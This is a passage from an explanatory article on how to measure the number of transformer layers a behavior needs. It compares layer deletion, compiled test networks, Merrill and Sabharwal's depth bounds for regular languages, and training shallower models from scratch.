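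A method that works on such a network might still fail on a language model, where many computations share the same vectors and a deletion disturbs all of them. *Tracr* acknowledges that nobody is likely to compile a full language model this way. *InterpBench* (2024) provides more realistic transformers, which implement a known circuit but have weights and activations similar to those of naturally trained ones. The paper uses these transformers to check how accurately automatic methods find the true circuit. It is unclear whether anyone has used either kind of network to check layer deletion.

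Another option is a task with a proved relation between depth and difficulty. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) studies regular languages, the patterns that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognize. In its experiments, the model reads a list of instructions for rearranging five objects and, after each instruction, has to give the combined effect of all the instructions so far. As with the family relations earlier, the model can combine neighboring instructions in pairs, so 64 instructions take six rounds.

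Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer with

4 · ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5

layers can recognize any given regular language on inputs of length n, where the brackets mean rounding up. They also note that no fixed number of layers is enough for every length, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory. They then trained models with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million sequences and recorded how far into a sequence the best model of each depth stayed at least 95% accurate. The results closely followed the formula

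layers = 4.8 · log₂ n − 15.8

The next table compares the two.

| Length of the list | Layers that provably suffice | Layers by the fitted formula |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 25 | 8 |
| 64 | 29 | 13 |
| 128 | 33 | 18 |
| 256 | 37 | 23 |

The trained models worked with far fewer layers than the proof requires, so the proof gives only an upper limit on the depth needed for a list of a given length. Its prediction of how depth grows with length was much more accurate. Each doubling of the list adds four layers in the proof and about five in the trained models.

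This would make a good test for layer deletion. A 24-layer model trained on the task answers after every instruction, so its answers at positions 32, 64 and 128 are matched behaviors, with the same format, the same 60 possible answers and a length of one token. If the minimum number of layers needed rose by about the same amount each time the position doubled, the deletion results would agree with the theory. But the model might spread its work over all 24 layers even for short lists. Deletion would then correctly show that this model needs nearly all its layers at position 32, although a shallower network could do the task. Merrill and Sabharwal trained separate models for each depth and didn't delete layers.

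### Training shallower models from scratch

Training a new model at each depth avoids the damage that deletion causes, because no layer receives an input it wasn't trained for. But this measures the smallest depth at which training can produce the behavior, rather than the depth an existing model uses for it. A new model might learn a method that needs fewer layers than the one a large model uses. It might also fail to learn a method that its layers could carry out, so a failure doesn't prove that the depth is too small.

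A success does prove that the depth is enough for a network of that width. Width matters because a wider network can sometimes compensate for having fewer layers, though extra width hardly helps on Merrill and Sabharwal's task. With six layers, each doubling of the width extended the list a model could handle by only about seven instructions. If that trend continued, a six-layer model would need vectors of about 26,000 numbers to handle 64 instructions, while a 13-layer model needs vectors of only 512.

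*The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models* (2023) applies the approach to language by pretraining models of different depths, then fine-tuning them on tasks that require combining familiar parts in new ways, such as turning new sentences into logical formulas. Deeper models generally did better, but most of the benefit came from the first few added layers, and on several tests adding more layers soon stopped improving scores. Depth may also help indirectly, because models that predict text better may generalize better whatever their depth.

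Math seems to need more layers. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) describes models with 4 to 20 layers trained on artificial grade-school math problems. A four-layer model did poorly even with vectors of 1,920 numbers. The paper attributes this to the planning a model must do internally before writing each step. When the training solutions spelled out that planning, the model needed fewer layers.

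The paper contrasts this with earlier findings that storing and retrieving knowledge depends only on a model's total size, even in transformers with two layers. Mistral's MMLU scores collapsed after pruning removed about a third of its layers, but if a two-layer network can recall facts, recall can't inherently require that much depth. A better explanation for the collapse is where Mistral stores its facts and how it retrieves them.

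Deletion experiments require access to a model's weights, so nearly all the evidence comes from open models, and most of those have fewer than 15 billion parameters. Rules that work on them can fail on a new design. Su and colleagues tested Qwen3.8 27B, a 64-layer model that uses a form of attention that needs less computation in three out of every four layers. When they used cosine similarity to choose a block of 16 layers to remove, the block included some of the first layers, and average accuracy on five tests fell from 72.8% to 42.2%. With a search that measured the damage directly, accuracy fell only to 64.9%.

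Few studies measure a single behavior, because most use benchmarks that mix many skills. Shrestha and colleagues' arithmetic and bracket tests come closer than most. But the intact Qwen wasn't equally accurate on the two tests, and the researchers chose which layers to remove by a general rule instead of searching for the best set for each behavior.
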